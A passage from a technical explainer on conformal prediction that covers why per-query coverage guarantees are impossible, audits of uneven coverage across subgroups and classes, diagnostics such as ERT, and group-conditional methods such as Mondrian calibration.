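If the errors are Gaussian with the same variance for everyone, the minimum is at $t=1$ for all the cases below. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, and a 99.5% interval extends 2.81, so keeping the promise makes the interval 43% wider. Smaller groups require even wider intervals. They also require more calibration examples, because the threshold is infinite unless $n \ge 1/(\alpha\delta) - 1$.

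| Smallest group covered | Marginal coverage needed | Extra width over a 95% interval | Fewest calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of patients | 99.5% | 43% | 199 |
| 4% | 99.8% | 58% | 499 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 78% | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 107% | 19,999 |

A guarantee for groups of at least 10% would not apply to the patients under 25 in the clinic example, who account for 4% of visits. It would also make intervals 43% wider if errors are Gaussian, and 77% wider if they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common.

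Groups of this size cause trouble because they can have any shape, even though a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 members of each. As with the two imaginary worlds that had the same record of rain, a sample can't show whether the answers are random given the features or follow a hidden, very irregular rule. If there is such a rule and the threshold hardly varies from one calibration to the next, the misses all fall on particular patients. Suppose these are 1% of all patients. A group made up of them and enough others to reach 10% of the population would have a miss rate of 10%. To exclude every such group, the method has to bring the overall miss rate down to 0.5%.

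A patient would hardly care about a group assembled this way. Barber and colleagues therefore restrict the promise to a chosen family of groups and ask how rich the family can be. They measure richness by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some group in the family contains that subset and none of the other points in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

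A group defined by an age range can include both of two patients aged 20 and 60, neither of them, or either one alone. With three patients of different ages, such as 20, 40 and 60, no range contains the youngest and the oldest without the one in between, so the VC dimension of age ranges is 2. The VC dimension of balls in $d$ dimensions, which group patients whose records are close together, is $d+1$.

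Barber and colleagues show that, with $n$ labelled examples, the restriction gains nothing if the family can shatter almost every collection of $2n+2$ points. In that case, 99.5% marginal coverage is again essentially the best solution. With 1,000 examples, this happens for balls in 2,001 dimensions. But if the VC dimension is far below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, they construct a method that keeps the promise, with intervals nearly as narrow as the best ones centred on the same model's predictions. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.10$, the expression is about 12, up to a constant that they leave unspecified. By this standard, age ranges look manageable, but balls around a text that a computer represents by a thousand numbers do not.

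Neither result covers the families in between. The negative result also concerns a promise that must hold for all exchangeable data. When the promise has to hold only for independent draws, Barber and colleagues could prove impossibility only if the dimension is far above $n^2$.

*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) concludes from the result for arbitrary groups that anything a method can achieve there follows trivially from ordinary marginal coverage. Later research has mostly pursued weaker goals than coverage for every query. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes two lines of work, one that makes coverage more even in practice but guarantees only average coverage, and one that guarantees a relaxed form of per-query coverage. The methods for groups named in advance are among the most useful of these.

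### Queries that recur

The theorem doesn't apply to a query whose exact features have positive probability. For such queries, Vovk describes a simple method that sets the threshold using only the calibration examples with the same features as the new query. These examples are exchangeable with the new query even after its features are known, so the ordinary proof gives per-query coverage. For a 90% target, nine matching examples are enough for a finite threshold, and a query that makes up 1% of the traffic appears about ten times in a calibration set of 1,000.

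The difficulty changes gradually between such common queries and ones that never recur. If the query $x_0$ has a small probability $p$, the samples from $P$ and $\tilde{P}$ in step 3 of the proof can differ only if at least one of the $n$ examples is $x_0$. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$. The set must therefore contain, on average, at least a share $1-\alpha-np$ of the possible answers. With 1,000 examples and a query that occurs once in 100,000, that is 89% of the answers, or 3.56 of the four diagnoses. For a query that occurs once in 1,000, $np$ is 1, so this bound is negative and therefore uninformative, but using the exact probability gives a minimum of about one diagnosis.

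Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied the same middle ground for a different target, a confidence interval for the average answer at given features. They found that whether the intervals can shrink as the data grow depends on how many distinct feature values account for most of the population. If this number is far above $n^2$, a sample will rarely contain the same value twice, so the features behave as if they were continuous and the intervals stay wide however much data there is. Below $n^2$, the intervals can shrink even if most values never appear in the sample. Prediction sets with per-query coverage are harder to shrink. With ten times as many equally common queries as labelled examples, the bound above still requires a set to include about 80% of all possible answers.

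An operator can make queries recur by recording less about them. A clinic that stores only sex and ten age bands has 20 kinds of patient and could calibrate for each. Twenty yes-or-no entries would give about a million possible combinations, although Lee and Barber note that in real data most of them may be very unlikely, so the effective number can be much smaller. But even a guarantee for each of the 20 kinds holds only on average over everyone of the same sex and age band, so a doctor who knows more about the patient faces the reference class problem again.

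### Do prompts recur?

Prompts to a language model are finite strings of text, so strictly speaking each has a positive probability. The practical question is whether that probability is large compared with $1/n$. Some evidence comes from research on semantic caches, which store earlier answers and reuse them when a new prompt looks similar enough.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) grouped queries from a web search log with their paraphrases. It found that 30% of the queries in the stream had no other query with the same meaning. In groups of 20 or more, a cache could in principle reuse an earlier answer for 96% of the queries. *SemanticALLI* (2026) tested 500 prompts and found no exact repeats, although 39% had a close match among earlier prompts. Those prompts were a purpose-built test set, so the figures are weak evidence about natural traffic.

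A cached answer to one question may be wrong for a similar one. *TweakLLM* (2025) used pairs of similar questions from Quora to measure how often a cache would reuse a wrong answer. At a moderate similarity threshold, about 10% of the reused answers didn't address the new question. The paper concludes that reuse is safe only for prompts that match almost exactly or follow a fixed template, and it predicts that matching will work less well on real conversations, which are more varied.

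These figures probably overstate how often queries recur in a calibration set, because a cache can search the whole log, while a calibration set contains only queries whose correct answer someone has established. Treating paraphrases as one query also changes the guarantee, because coverage is then an average over the paraphrases, and the model may answer some wordings better than others. This may be worthwhile for short, popular questions, but a long prompt with a user's own document attached effectively never recurs.

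### Assumptions that restore per-query coverage

The proof depends on being able to change the answers at one query without changing anything else. Any assumption that rules this out can make per-query coverage possible.

The linear model with Gaussian noise takes it away completely, because the answers at all other queries determine the line on which the average answer at $x_0$ must lie. For features $x$, the textbook interval is

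$$x^\top\hat\beta \;\pm\; t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + x^\top(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})^{-1}x},$$

where $\hat\beta$ contains the fitted coefficients, $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated noise, $\mathbf{X}$ holds the features of the labelled examples and $t$ comes from a standard table. The square root makes the interval wider for unusual features, where the line is less certain. Tibshirani and colleagues explain why this works for each query. The prediction error, divided by $\hat\sigma$ times the square root, follows the same known distribution whatever the features are.

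The coverage depends on how well the model fits. Lei and Wasserman tried a textbook example in which a linear model predicts the fuel consumption of about 400 cars from their horsepower. The textbook had already transformed the data to make the relationship roughly linear. The model's 90% intervals were meant to have that coverage for each car, but they had it only on average, much as a marginal guarantee would provide. They were too wide for cars with low horsepower and too narrow for powerful ones, because the noise wasn't the same for all cars.

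A weaker assumption is that the answer equals an unknown function of the features plus noise with the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution for everyone. Barber and colleagues note that if the model also learns the function accurately, the split conformal interval is nearly the narrowest valid one. Coverage is then close to the target for most queries, even though every interval has the same width. The blood-pressure clinic can't rely on this if patients under 25 respond more erratically than others.

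Smoothness, an even weaker assumption, means that queries with similar features have similar distributions of answers. Lei and Wasserman divide the feature space into small cells and calibrate separately in each one, which guarantees coverage on average within each cell under any distribution. Suppose a cell has 90% coverage on average, the method reports the same set of answers for every query in it, and the probability that a given set contains the correct answer differs by at most 2 percentage points between queries. Then every query in the cell has at least 88% coverage. As the sample grows, the cells can shrink, and under Lei and Wasserman's smoothness conditions, per-query coverage approaches the target everywhere.

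This takes a lot of data. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the cells have sides of 0.1, one feature gives ten cells and ten features give ten billion. Each cell needs at least nine examples for a 90% target. Lei and Wasserman prove that, in the simplest case of their conditions, the difference between the reported set and the ideal one shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(d+3)}$ with $n$ examples and $d$ features, and that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the difference takes about 16 times as much data with one feature and about 8,000 times as much with ten. They also say that their method isn't suitable for problems with many features. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) proves similar limits on how fast the error in coverage itself can shrink under smoothness assumptions, for methods whose sets have roughly the right size.

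The sample also cannot confirm that the distribution is smooth, since a smooth distribution and one with a hidden exception produce practically the same data. Somebody has to judge whether the assumption of smoothness is plausible. Patients with nearly identical records probably respond alike to a drug most of the time. The assumption is much more doubtful for text, because adding the word "not" to a long question hardly changes its wording but can reverse the correct answer.

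### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem excludes only a guarantee of even coverage that holds without assumptions. It does not imply that coverage must be uneven, although people sometimes read it that way. A particular system may have nearly even coverage, even though nobody can certify it. Angelopoulos and colleagues make this point for finitely many kinds of query. If the scores have similar distributions for every kind, a single threshold gives each kind about the same coverage.

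An example from Lei and Wasserman shows how much coverage for a single query can depend on the choice of score. The feature $x$ and the answer $y$ are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. With the score $|y|$ and a large calibration set, the 90% interval is $\pm 1.645$ and coverage is 90% for every query. The score $x^2 + y^2$ instead gives the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the pairs, which is a circle with a radius of 2.146. The prediction set for a query is then the slice of the circle at its $x$.

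| Feature $x$ | Coverage with score $\lvert y\rvert$ | Coverage with score $x^2+y^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 90% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
| above 2.146 | 90% | 0% |

Both methods have the same marginal guarantee on the same data. With the second score, the 3% of queries furthest from the centre always get an empty set. The difference between the methods comes from a poor choice of score, which an operator can correct. The impossibility theorem can't explain it, because the theorem applies equally to both methods.

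For the same reason, the theorem does not justify 45% coverage on hard questions. If the operator can recognise hard questions in advance and they make up a tenth of the traffic, they recur often enough for the operator to measure their coverage and set a separate threshold for them.

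## Subgroups with low coverage, and how to find them

Split conformal prediction uses the same threshold for every query, so queries on which the model makes small errors get more coverage than the target, and queries on which it makes large errors get less. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) states this as a theorem. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the pooled scores. A group has less than 90% coverage if its own 90th percentile is above the threshold, and more if it is below. All groups have 90% coverage only if their 90th percentiles are equal, and groups with equal 90th percentiles may still have different 95th percentiles.

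Suppose that a model's errors follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for easy queries and 2 for hard ones. If hard queries are a share $w$ of the traffic, the threshold $q$ solves

$$(1-w)\,[2\Phi(q)-1] \;+\; w\,[2\Phi(q/2)-1] \;=\; 0.90,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Share of hard queries | Threshold | Coverage of easy queries | Coverage of hard queries |
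|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.19 | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 2.61 | 99.1% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 1.81 | 93.0% | 63.4% |
| 1% | 1.66 | 90.3% | 59.3% |

The rarer the hard queries are, the less they affect the threshold and the lower their coverage. Their coverage approaches 58.9% as their share shrinks to zero, or 26% if their errors are five times as spread out as those of the other queries. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the pooled percentile more precise.

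The theorem doesn't identify the groups with large scores or the size of their shortfall. Somebody has to measure both.

### Image classes with zero coverage

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) audits three image classifiers: OpenAI's CLIP, its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and Google's SigLIP. These models compare a picture with the names of the candidate classes, so they need no training on labelled examples of those classes. Sharma and Dutta calibrated the thresholds on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and then applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each class. Their main nonconformity score is the total probability of all classes that the model ranks at least as high as the candidate.

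With a 90% target, average coverage on the drawings was 86% for all three models. The worst classes had 0% coverage, and 10–12% of classes were below 70%.

Even if every class had coverage of exactly 90%, about 38% of them would measure below 90% by chance on samples of 50 drawings each, so the 41–44% that Sharma and Dutta report is weak evidence of a problem. The lowest of 1,000 such measurements would typically be about 74%. In their simulations of a method with 90% coverage for every class, only one run in 40 had any class below 70%, so chance can't explain a hundred or more classes below 70%.

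The failing classes are mostly those the models recognise poorly in drawings. The prediction set contained the right class 97–99% of the time when the model's first choice was correct, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. Classes the models rarely recognise therefore have low coverage, and the many classes they recognise well keep the average up.

A deployer with only the labelled photographs could hardly have predicted which classes would have low coverage on drawings. For CLIP, a class's coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the model's accuracy on those drawings, but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs of the same class.

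Raising the coverage target to 99.9% still left CLIP's worst class with only 31% coverage, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes. The three models date from 2021 to 2023, but better models of the same kind may not solve the problem either. Larger versions were much more accurate, yet 10–13% of their classes still had coverage below 70%.

### Failures without a distribution shift

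Moving from photographs to drawings violates exchangeability, so the conformal guarantee didn't apply to the drawings. But coverage can be just as uneven when the guarantee holds. On ImageNet's own photographs, average coverage was on target, but coverage for the worst class was about 20%. Sharma and Dutta also calibrated and tested the models on photographs of 196 types of car. CLIP's coverage was 90% on average but 18% for the worst type, although chance alone would rarely push the lowest measured coverage below 56%. OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which identified about 90% of the cars correctly compared with 64% for CLIP, had hardly any types below 56% coverage.

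Rafe and Das measured coverage for groups of people, using police records of 4.04 million Texas crashes. Seven models predicted a driver's injury on a five-step scale from no injury to death. Rafe and Das defined four groups of drivers before looking at any calibration outcomes. They used one driver per crash and split the crashes at random, with about 809,000 for calibration and another 810,000 for testing, so there was no shift between the two sets. The table gives coverage for three of the models with a single threshold and a 90% target. Ordered logit is a traditional statistical model for ordered outcomes, and gradient boosting combines many decision trees.

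| Group | Test records | Ordered logit | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclists | 8,530 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 58.3% |
| Unrestrained drivers | 10,335 | 82.2% | 89.0% | 37.4% |
| Rural roads, 55 mph or more | 91,805 | 87.4% | 89.9% | 62.4% |
| Other drivers | 699,412 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| All | 810,082 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The 37.4% figure is an outlier. Rafe and Das trained the gradient boosting model with extra weight on the rare severe injuries, which made its probabilities much less accurate than those of the other models. The other six models had coverage of 82–90% for unrestrained drivers and 83–88% for motorcyclists. These smaller shortfalls are probably more typical, and most of them are too large to be chance because each group has more than 8,000 records.

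The shortfall also depends on the score. When Rafe and Das kept the ordered-logit probabilities but changed the score to one minus the probability, coverage rose from 84% to 91% for motorcyclists and from 82% to 87% for unrestrained drivers. Overall coverage and average set size stayed the same. For gradient boosting, the same change lowered coverage in both groups. An audit result therefore applies only to the combination of model and score that the auditor tested.

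Medical studies have found similar gaps between groups of patients. In the Alzheimer's data of *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, high-risk subgroups had coverage below the target in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. Groups defined by clinical risk fell short by 6.1 percentage points on average. Demographic groups were on target on average, but coverage was about 5 points short for patients aged 80 or over and up to 9 points short for patients with little education. The 68 combinations are not independent, because they come from only 17 pairings of a patient cohort with an attribute.

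*Beyond Mean Absolute Error* examines models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Conformal intervals had overall coverage of about 90% or more, but coverage was below target in every ancestry category that plausibly included Black patients. The shortfall was 20–30 percentage points in the smallest categories, where the estimates are also least certain because there are so few patients. An audit of accuracy would not have found the problem, because the predicted doses were about as accurate for Black patients as for others. Two groups can have the same average error even if one has more very large errors.

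Coverage can be low for the group that matters most to a doctor. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for images of ordinary moles and below it for melanoma and all the other classes.

Other studies found little or no gap. In *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), coverage was at or above 90% in every age and sex group examined. The paper presents this as confirmation of the marginal guarantee, but that guarantee also allows large differences between groups.

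*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) tests a classifier of skin conditions on people with different skin types. Overall coverage was 90%, and the skin type with the lowest coverage had 86%. Calibrating separately for each skin type guarantees 90% on average for every type, but the lowest figure was still 86%. Much of the 4-point shortfall may therefore be due to chance, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low.

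### What a distribution shift adds

A shift in the data can make many more classes fail. Sharma and Dutta found almost no failing classes in photographs of 101 dishes. After they blurred the photographs, OpenCLIP's average coverage fell to 81%, and 52% of its classes had coverage too low for chance to plausibly explain.

A deployer who has some new labelled cases can at least notice a drop in average coverage. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* trained a classifier of pancreatic tumours on some groups of patients and applied it to another. None of the four conformal methods it tried got above about 85% coverage, against a target of 95%.

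But a shift can also leave average coverage at or above the target while coverage for some classes falls below it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage under six shifts, using a single threshold from the old data and a 90% target.

| Calibration data → new data | Classes | Average coverage | Worst class |
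|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects: clip art → photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% |
| Objects: sketches → photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% |
| Human actions: new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% |
| Human actions: new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% |
| Small photographs: clean → corrupted | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% |
| Human actions: different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% |

In the first row, average coverage is 8 points above the target, yet one class has coverage of only 19%.

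Han and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, an operator cannot work out the right threshold for each class from the old labelled data and new unlabelled queries, however many there are. Suppose that the skin clinic's model moves to a second hospital, where some photographs are blurry and the model gives melanoma a low probability in all of them. It could be that none of the blurry photographs shows melanoma, or that many do. The photographs are the same in either case, so a method that has no diagnoses from the second hospital must treat them the same way. To cover melanoma if many do show it, the method has to include melanoma in the sets for many of the blurry photographs, which makes those sets needlessly large if none do.

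The result allows any kind of shift, but some kinds do not lower class coverage. If only the frequencies of the diagnoses change, and melanomas look the same at both hospitals, a threshold calibrated on melanomas at the first hospital still gives the same coverage for melanomas at the second.

In general, however, somebody has to label new cases. Han and colleagues give a procedure that sets a threshold for each of $K$ classes so that, with confidence $1-\delta$, every class has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. For the thresholds to be finite, the number of labels $m$ in each class must satisfy

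$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With a 90% target and 95% confidence, the bare minimum is 74 labels per class for the 60 human actions, or 4,440 in total, and 101 per class for 1,000 classes. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary separate calibration on the same labels, though ordinary calibration lacks the confidence guarantee. With 149, they were still 2.25 times as large.

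To get every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, an operator needs a number of labels per class proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes an equal number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate. Rare classes require even more labeling if the operator can't choose which cases to label. For a class that makes up one query in a thousand, the operator would have to label about 74,000 random queries to find 74 examples.

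### Testing one group

The simplest diagnostic is coverage by group, the share of a group's labelled test cases in which the prediction set contains the correct answer. It requires a record of which cases belong to the group, and it is unreliable if the group is small.

Suppose the blood-pressure clinic suspects that coverage for patients under 25 is 80% instead of 90%. It collects 78 new patients of that age, none of them from the calibration set, and decides to raise an alarm if the range is wrong for 13 or more. If coverage is really 90%, the number of misses has a binomial distribution with 78 trials and a probability of 0.10, and the chance of a false alarm is 4.5%. If coverage is 80%, the chance of an alarm is 81%. By the usual standard of at most 5% false alarms and at least 80% detection, 78 is about the smallest number that will do. Worse failures take fewer cases to detect:

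| True coverage of the group | Labelled cases needed | Misses that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 3 |
| 70% | 25 | 6 |
| 80% | 78 | 13 |
| 85% | about 270 | 36 |

Since patients under 25 account for 4% of visits, a random sample would need about 1,950 visits to include 78 of them. A test with few cases can also miss low coverage. If the clinic tested 20 patients and raised an alarm at five or more misses, it would detect coverage of 80% only 37% of the time.

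Low coverage in a group defined by the correct answer, such as all patients with melanoma, does not always mean that per-query coverage is low. Suppose that 5% of the photographs that look exactly like eczema actually show ringworm. The set {eczema} is right for 95% of these photographs, so per-query coverage is above target, but it misses every case of ringworm among them. The low coverage still matters to patients with ringworm, but they can't know beforehand that they belong to this group.

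### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests many groups can expect some false alarms, where the test flags a group whose coverage is adequate. Suppose 100 separate groups all have 90% coverage, and the auditor applies the clinic's test to 78 cases from each. The expected number of false alarms is 4.5, and the chance of at least one is 99%. With 20 groups, the chance of at least one is still 60%.

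One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 100 groups, each test is allowed a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and detecting 80% coverage takes about 200 cases per group instead of 78. Another remedy is to search half of the data for suspicious groups and test only those groups on the other half.

Averaging over groups doesn't remove sampling noise. Researchers often report the coverage gap, which is the average absolute difference between each group's measured coverage and the target. If the target is 90% and every group has true coverage of 90% and 50 test cases, the gap will still be about 3.3 percentage points by chance alone.

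### Searching without named groups

Low coverage may affect a group that nobody has thought to name. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to look for such groups and proposes a new one.

**Coverage by set size** groups test cases by the size of their prediction sets and measures coverage in each group. It needs no information about the queries. On ImageNet-Sketch, Sharma and Dutta found coverage of 59–85% for sets with more than 100 classes, although one might expect the largest sets to be the safest. Each size range needs as many labelled cases as any other group, and very large sets may be rare. The measure is useless if all sets have the same size, as with the fixed-width interval for blood pressure.

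**Worst-slab coverage** searches through slices of the feature space. For a direction $v$ and two limits $a$ and $b$, a slab contains all queries with

$$a \le v^\top x \le b.$$

With two features, a slab could contain all patients whose age plus twice their body-mass index is between 80 and 100. The auditor tries many random directions, often a thousand, and reports the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a given share of the test cases, such as 10%. Because the search includes a huge number of groups, the reported figure is too low even when all groups have the same true coverage. The error grows with the number of features and shrinks only slowly as test cases are added. Choosing the slab on one half of the data and measuring its coverage on the other half would remove this bias.

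Braun and colleagues propose a measure called **ERT** (excess risk of the target coverage). The auditor trains a classifier to predict from a query's features whether the query's prediction set will contain the correct answer. If coverage is 90% for every query, no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting 90%. If a classifier does better on cases it wasn't trained on, coverage must be uneven.

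The version that Braun and colleagues recommend uses only whether the classifier's prediction $h(x)$ is above or below the target. With $Z = 1$ for a hit and $Z = 0$ for a miss, each test case contributes

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(h(X) - 0.90\big)\,(Z - 0.90),$$

and the ERT is the average of these contributions. Suppose that the classifier picks out 10% of patients as having low coverage, and that their sets are right 60% of the time. They contribute $0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.03$. With overall coverage of 90%, the other patients have 93.3%, and they contribute $0.90 \times 0.033 = 0.03$. The ERT is 0.06, so coverage differs from the target by 6 points on average. A version with squared differences estimates much the same quantity as Colombo's variance.

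Braun and colleagues compared the measures on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how much the answers varied. They used 1,500 test cases and two kinds of interval, one with a fixed width and one with exactly 90% coverage for every query.

| Measure | Fixed-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
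| Coverage gap across clusters of similar queries | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Gap across set sizes | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

Only the ERT clearly distinguished the two kinds of interval. The clusters failed because each mixed high-coverage queries with low-coverage ones. With 5,000 test cases, the coverage gap was still almost the same for both kinds of interval, and even with 50,000, worst-slab coverage indicated that the ideal intervals failed. The simulation suits the ERT because coverage depends on a single feature, and a classifier can easily learn that relationship. On eight real datasets, though, standard classifiers also detected about twice as much unevenness in coverage as clusters did.

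A low ERT is weaker evidence of even coverage than a high ERT is of uneven coverage. Apart from sampling error, the ERT doesn't overestimate the true unevenness, but it can underestimate it if the classifier is poor or lacks the feature that matters. It is also an average, so it gives little weight to small groups. If the target is 90%, and 1% of queries have no coverage while the rest have just above 90%, the true average distance from the target is 1.8 percentage points.

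When a question has a single correct answer, its coverage is either 0% or 100%. The average distance from a 90% target is therefore 18 points for every method whose average coverage is exactly 90%. Here, the ERT instead measures how much of that distance the classifier can predict from the questions.

Braun and colleagues also suggest using the classifier's prediction for a query to estimate that query's coverage, instead of using the overall 90%. For a patient under 25, this estimate could be much closer to the true coverage. But it has no guarantee, and the impossibility theorem still applies.

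## Guarantees for groups and similar cases

A classifier's estimate of coverage for patients under 25 comes with no guarantee, but the clinic can get one by naming that group before it calibrates. Several guarantees of this kind lie between marginal and per-query coverage. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest and shows what a doctor could tell a 23-year-old woman under each one if the target is 90%.

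| Guarantee | What the doctor may say |
|---|---|
| Marginal | "The range is right for at least 90% of our patients." |
| Separate groups | "It is right for at least 90% of our patients under 25." |
| Overlapping groups | "It is right for at least 90% of our patients under 25, and for at least 90% of the women." |
| A chosen class of weighted averages | "It is right at least 90% of the time even if patients count in proportion to their age." |
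| Localised | "It is right for at least 90% of patients of about your age." |
| Per-query | "It is right for at least 90% of patients with exactly your record." |

All of these percentages are also averages over calibration sets, unless the method adds a statement about the particular calibration set used. Some guarantees in the middle of the order cannot be ranked against each other, since a guarantee for patients of similar age does not imply one for women, or the reverse. Vovk distinguishes eight notions of validity, according to which of the calibration set, the query's features and the correct answer are held fixed, if any.

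### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest method calibrates each group on its own cases. Vovk and collaborators introduced it in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction. The clinic sorts its calibration patients by age group, computes a threshold for each group, and applies to each new patient the threshold for their group. The usual proof still works, as it did for recurring queries, because a new patient under 25 is exchangeable with the calibration patients under 25.

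In the clinic with 99 calibration patients, 12 of the 100 patients, counting the new one, were under 25, and all ten misses were in that group. With a separate threshold for each age group, the threshold for a new patient under 25 uses only the scores of the 11 calibration patients of that age. It is the score with rank $\lceil 0.90 \times 12 \rceil = 11$, the largest of them. The chance of a miss falls from 10 in 12 to 1 in 12. For an older patient, it rises from zero to 8 in 88, or 9%.

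Equalizing coverage across groups does not necessarily make the sets larger on average. In the example where 10% of queries had errors twice as spread out as the rest, the single threshold was 1.81. Separate thresholds would be 1.645 for the easy queries and 3.29 for the hard ones, and their average over all queries is also 1.81.

Finding enough cases is difficult because, at $\alpha = 0.10$, every group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for a finite threshold. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that, below that minimum, a deterministic rule must report the largest possible set if it uses only the group's own scores, ignores their order and must be valid for all exchangeable data. Methods that borrow data from other groups can avoid this result. Even with nine cases, 13% of calibrations ($0.8^9$) would have coverage below 80% for the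 group.

Combining attributes makes the groups small quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups, so nine cases in each would take 9,216 labels and 100 in each would take 102,400. Random sampling would take many more labels, because some combinations are rare.

An operator can also group cases by the correct answer, so that each candidate diagnosis has its own threshold. In the skin example, melanoma was left out of the set because its score of 0.86 was above the common threshold of 0.80. If melanomas in the calibration set tend to have high scores, the melanoma threshold might be 0.90, and the set for this photograph would include melanoma. The guarantee would be that the set includes melanoma for at least 90% of melanomas.

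### Equalised coverage in a survey of medical care

In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed Mondrian calibration as a tool for fairness. The goal, which they called equalised coverage, is the same coverage for every protected group, such as a race or a sex. They demonstrated it on 15,656 people from a 2016 US survey of medical expenditure, using a neural network to predict how much medical care each person used, on a logarithmic scale. The target coverage was 90%, and they averaged the results over 40 random splits of the data.

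| Calibration | Group | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | Non-white | 92.0% | 2.91 |
| One threshold for everyone | White | 87.1% | 2.91 |
| Separate thresholds | Non-white | 90.4% | 2.74 |
| Separate thresholds | White | 90.2% | 3.15 |

The original 5-point gap was partly due to the choice of score. When Romano and colleagues built the intervals from estimated quantiles, which let the width vary from person to person, a single threshold already gave 90.5% and 89.4% coverage.

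With separate thresholds, white people get wider intervals, which could also be considered unfair. Romano and colleagues reply that the difference in width should stay visible because it shows decision makers where the model predicts poorly and may prompt them to collect better data. Their method also requires each person's race, which an operator may not have recorded or may not be allowed to use.

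Equal coverage can also be defined among people from different groups who have the same outcome. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes this definition and finds that it is generally incompatible with equalised coverage, which requires the same overall coverage in each group. Suppose that in both groups the interval contains the true value for 95% of light users of medical care and 75% of heavy users. If heavy users make up 10% of one group and 40% of the other, overall coverage is 93% and 87%. Raising the second group's coverage to 93% would give some of its members higher coverage than people in the first group with the same use of care.

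### Groups that overlap

A clinic may want guarantees for women and for patients under 25 without needing one for every combination. Aldirawi and Guo calibrate each group separately and give a patient who belongs to several groups the largest of their thresholds. A larger threshold can only widen the patient's range, so the guarantee still holds for every group. Ten yes-or-no attributes need only 20 thresholds, and if each attribute splits the patients evenly, 200 random calibration cases will include about 100 from each group. But many patients get wider ranges than they need. If the groups leave some patients out and the clinic also wants marginal coverage, it has to add "all patients" as a group.

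Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, fit the thresholds for all groups together. A patient's threshold is the sum of one contribution from each group $G$ that the patient belongs to:

$$q(x) = \sum_{G} \beta_G \,\mathbf{1}\{x \in G\}.$$

They find the contributions $\beta_G$ by quantile regression on the calibration scores. For a 90% target, this method minimises the total pinball loss, which is 0.9 for every unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for every unit by which it falls below. Raising $\beta_G$ slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each group member whose score is above the threshold and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each member below. The two effects balance when one member in ten is above. At the minimum they balance for every group, so each group has about 90% coverage on the calibration set, even if the groups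 overlap.

Jung and colleagues give a second algorithm for a stronger goal, multivalid coverage. It requires target coverage for each group and also among members of the group who received about the same threshold. Without the second requirement, 90% coverage for women could be the average of 83% for those with narrow ranges and 97% for an equal number with wide ones.

For the quantile regression, Jung and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one calibration set gives every group coverage close to the target. But with $n$ calibration cases, their bound on the error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many cases. The bound also requires assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

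### Per-query coverage as a list of weighted averages

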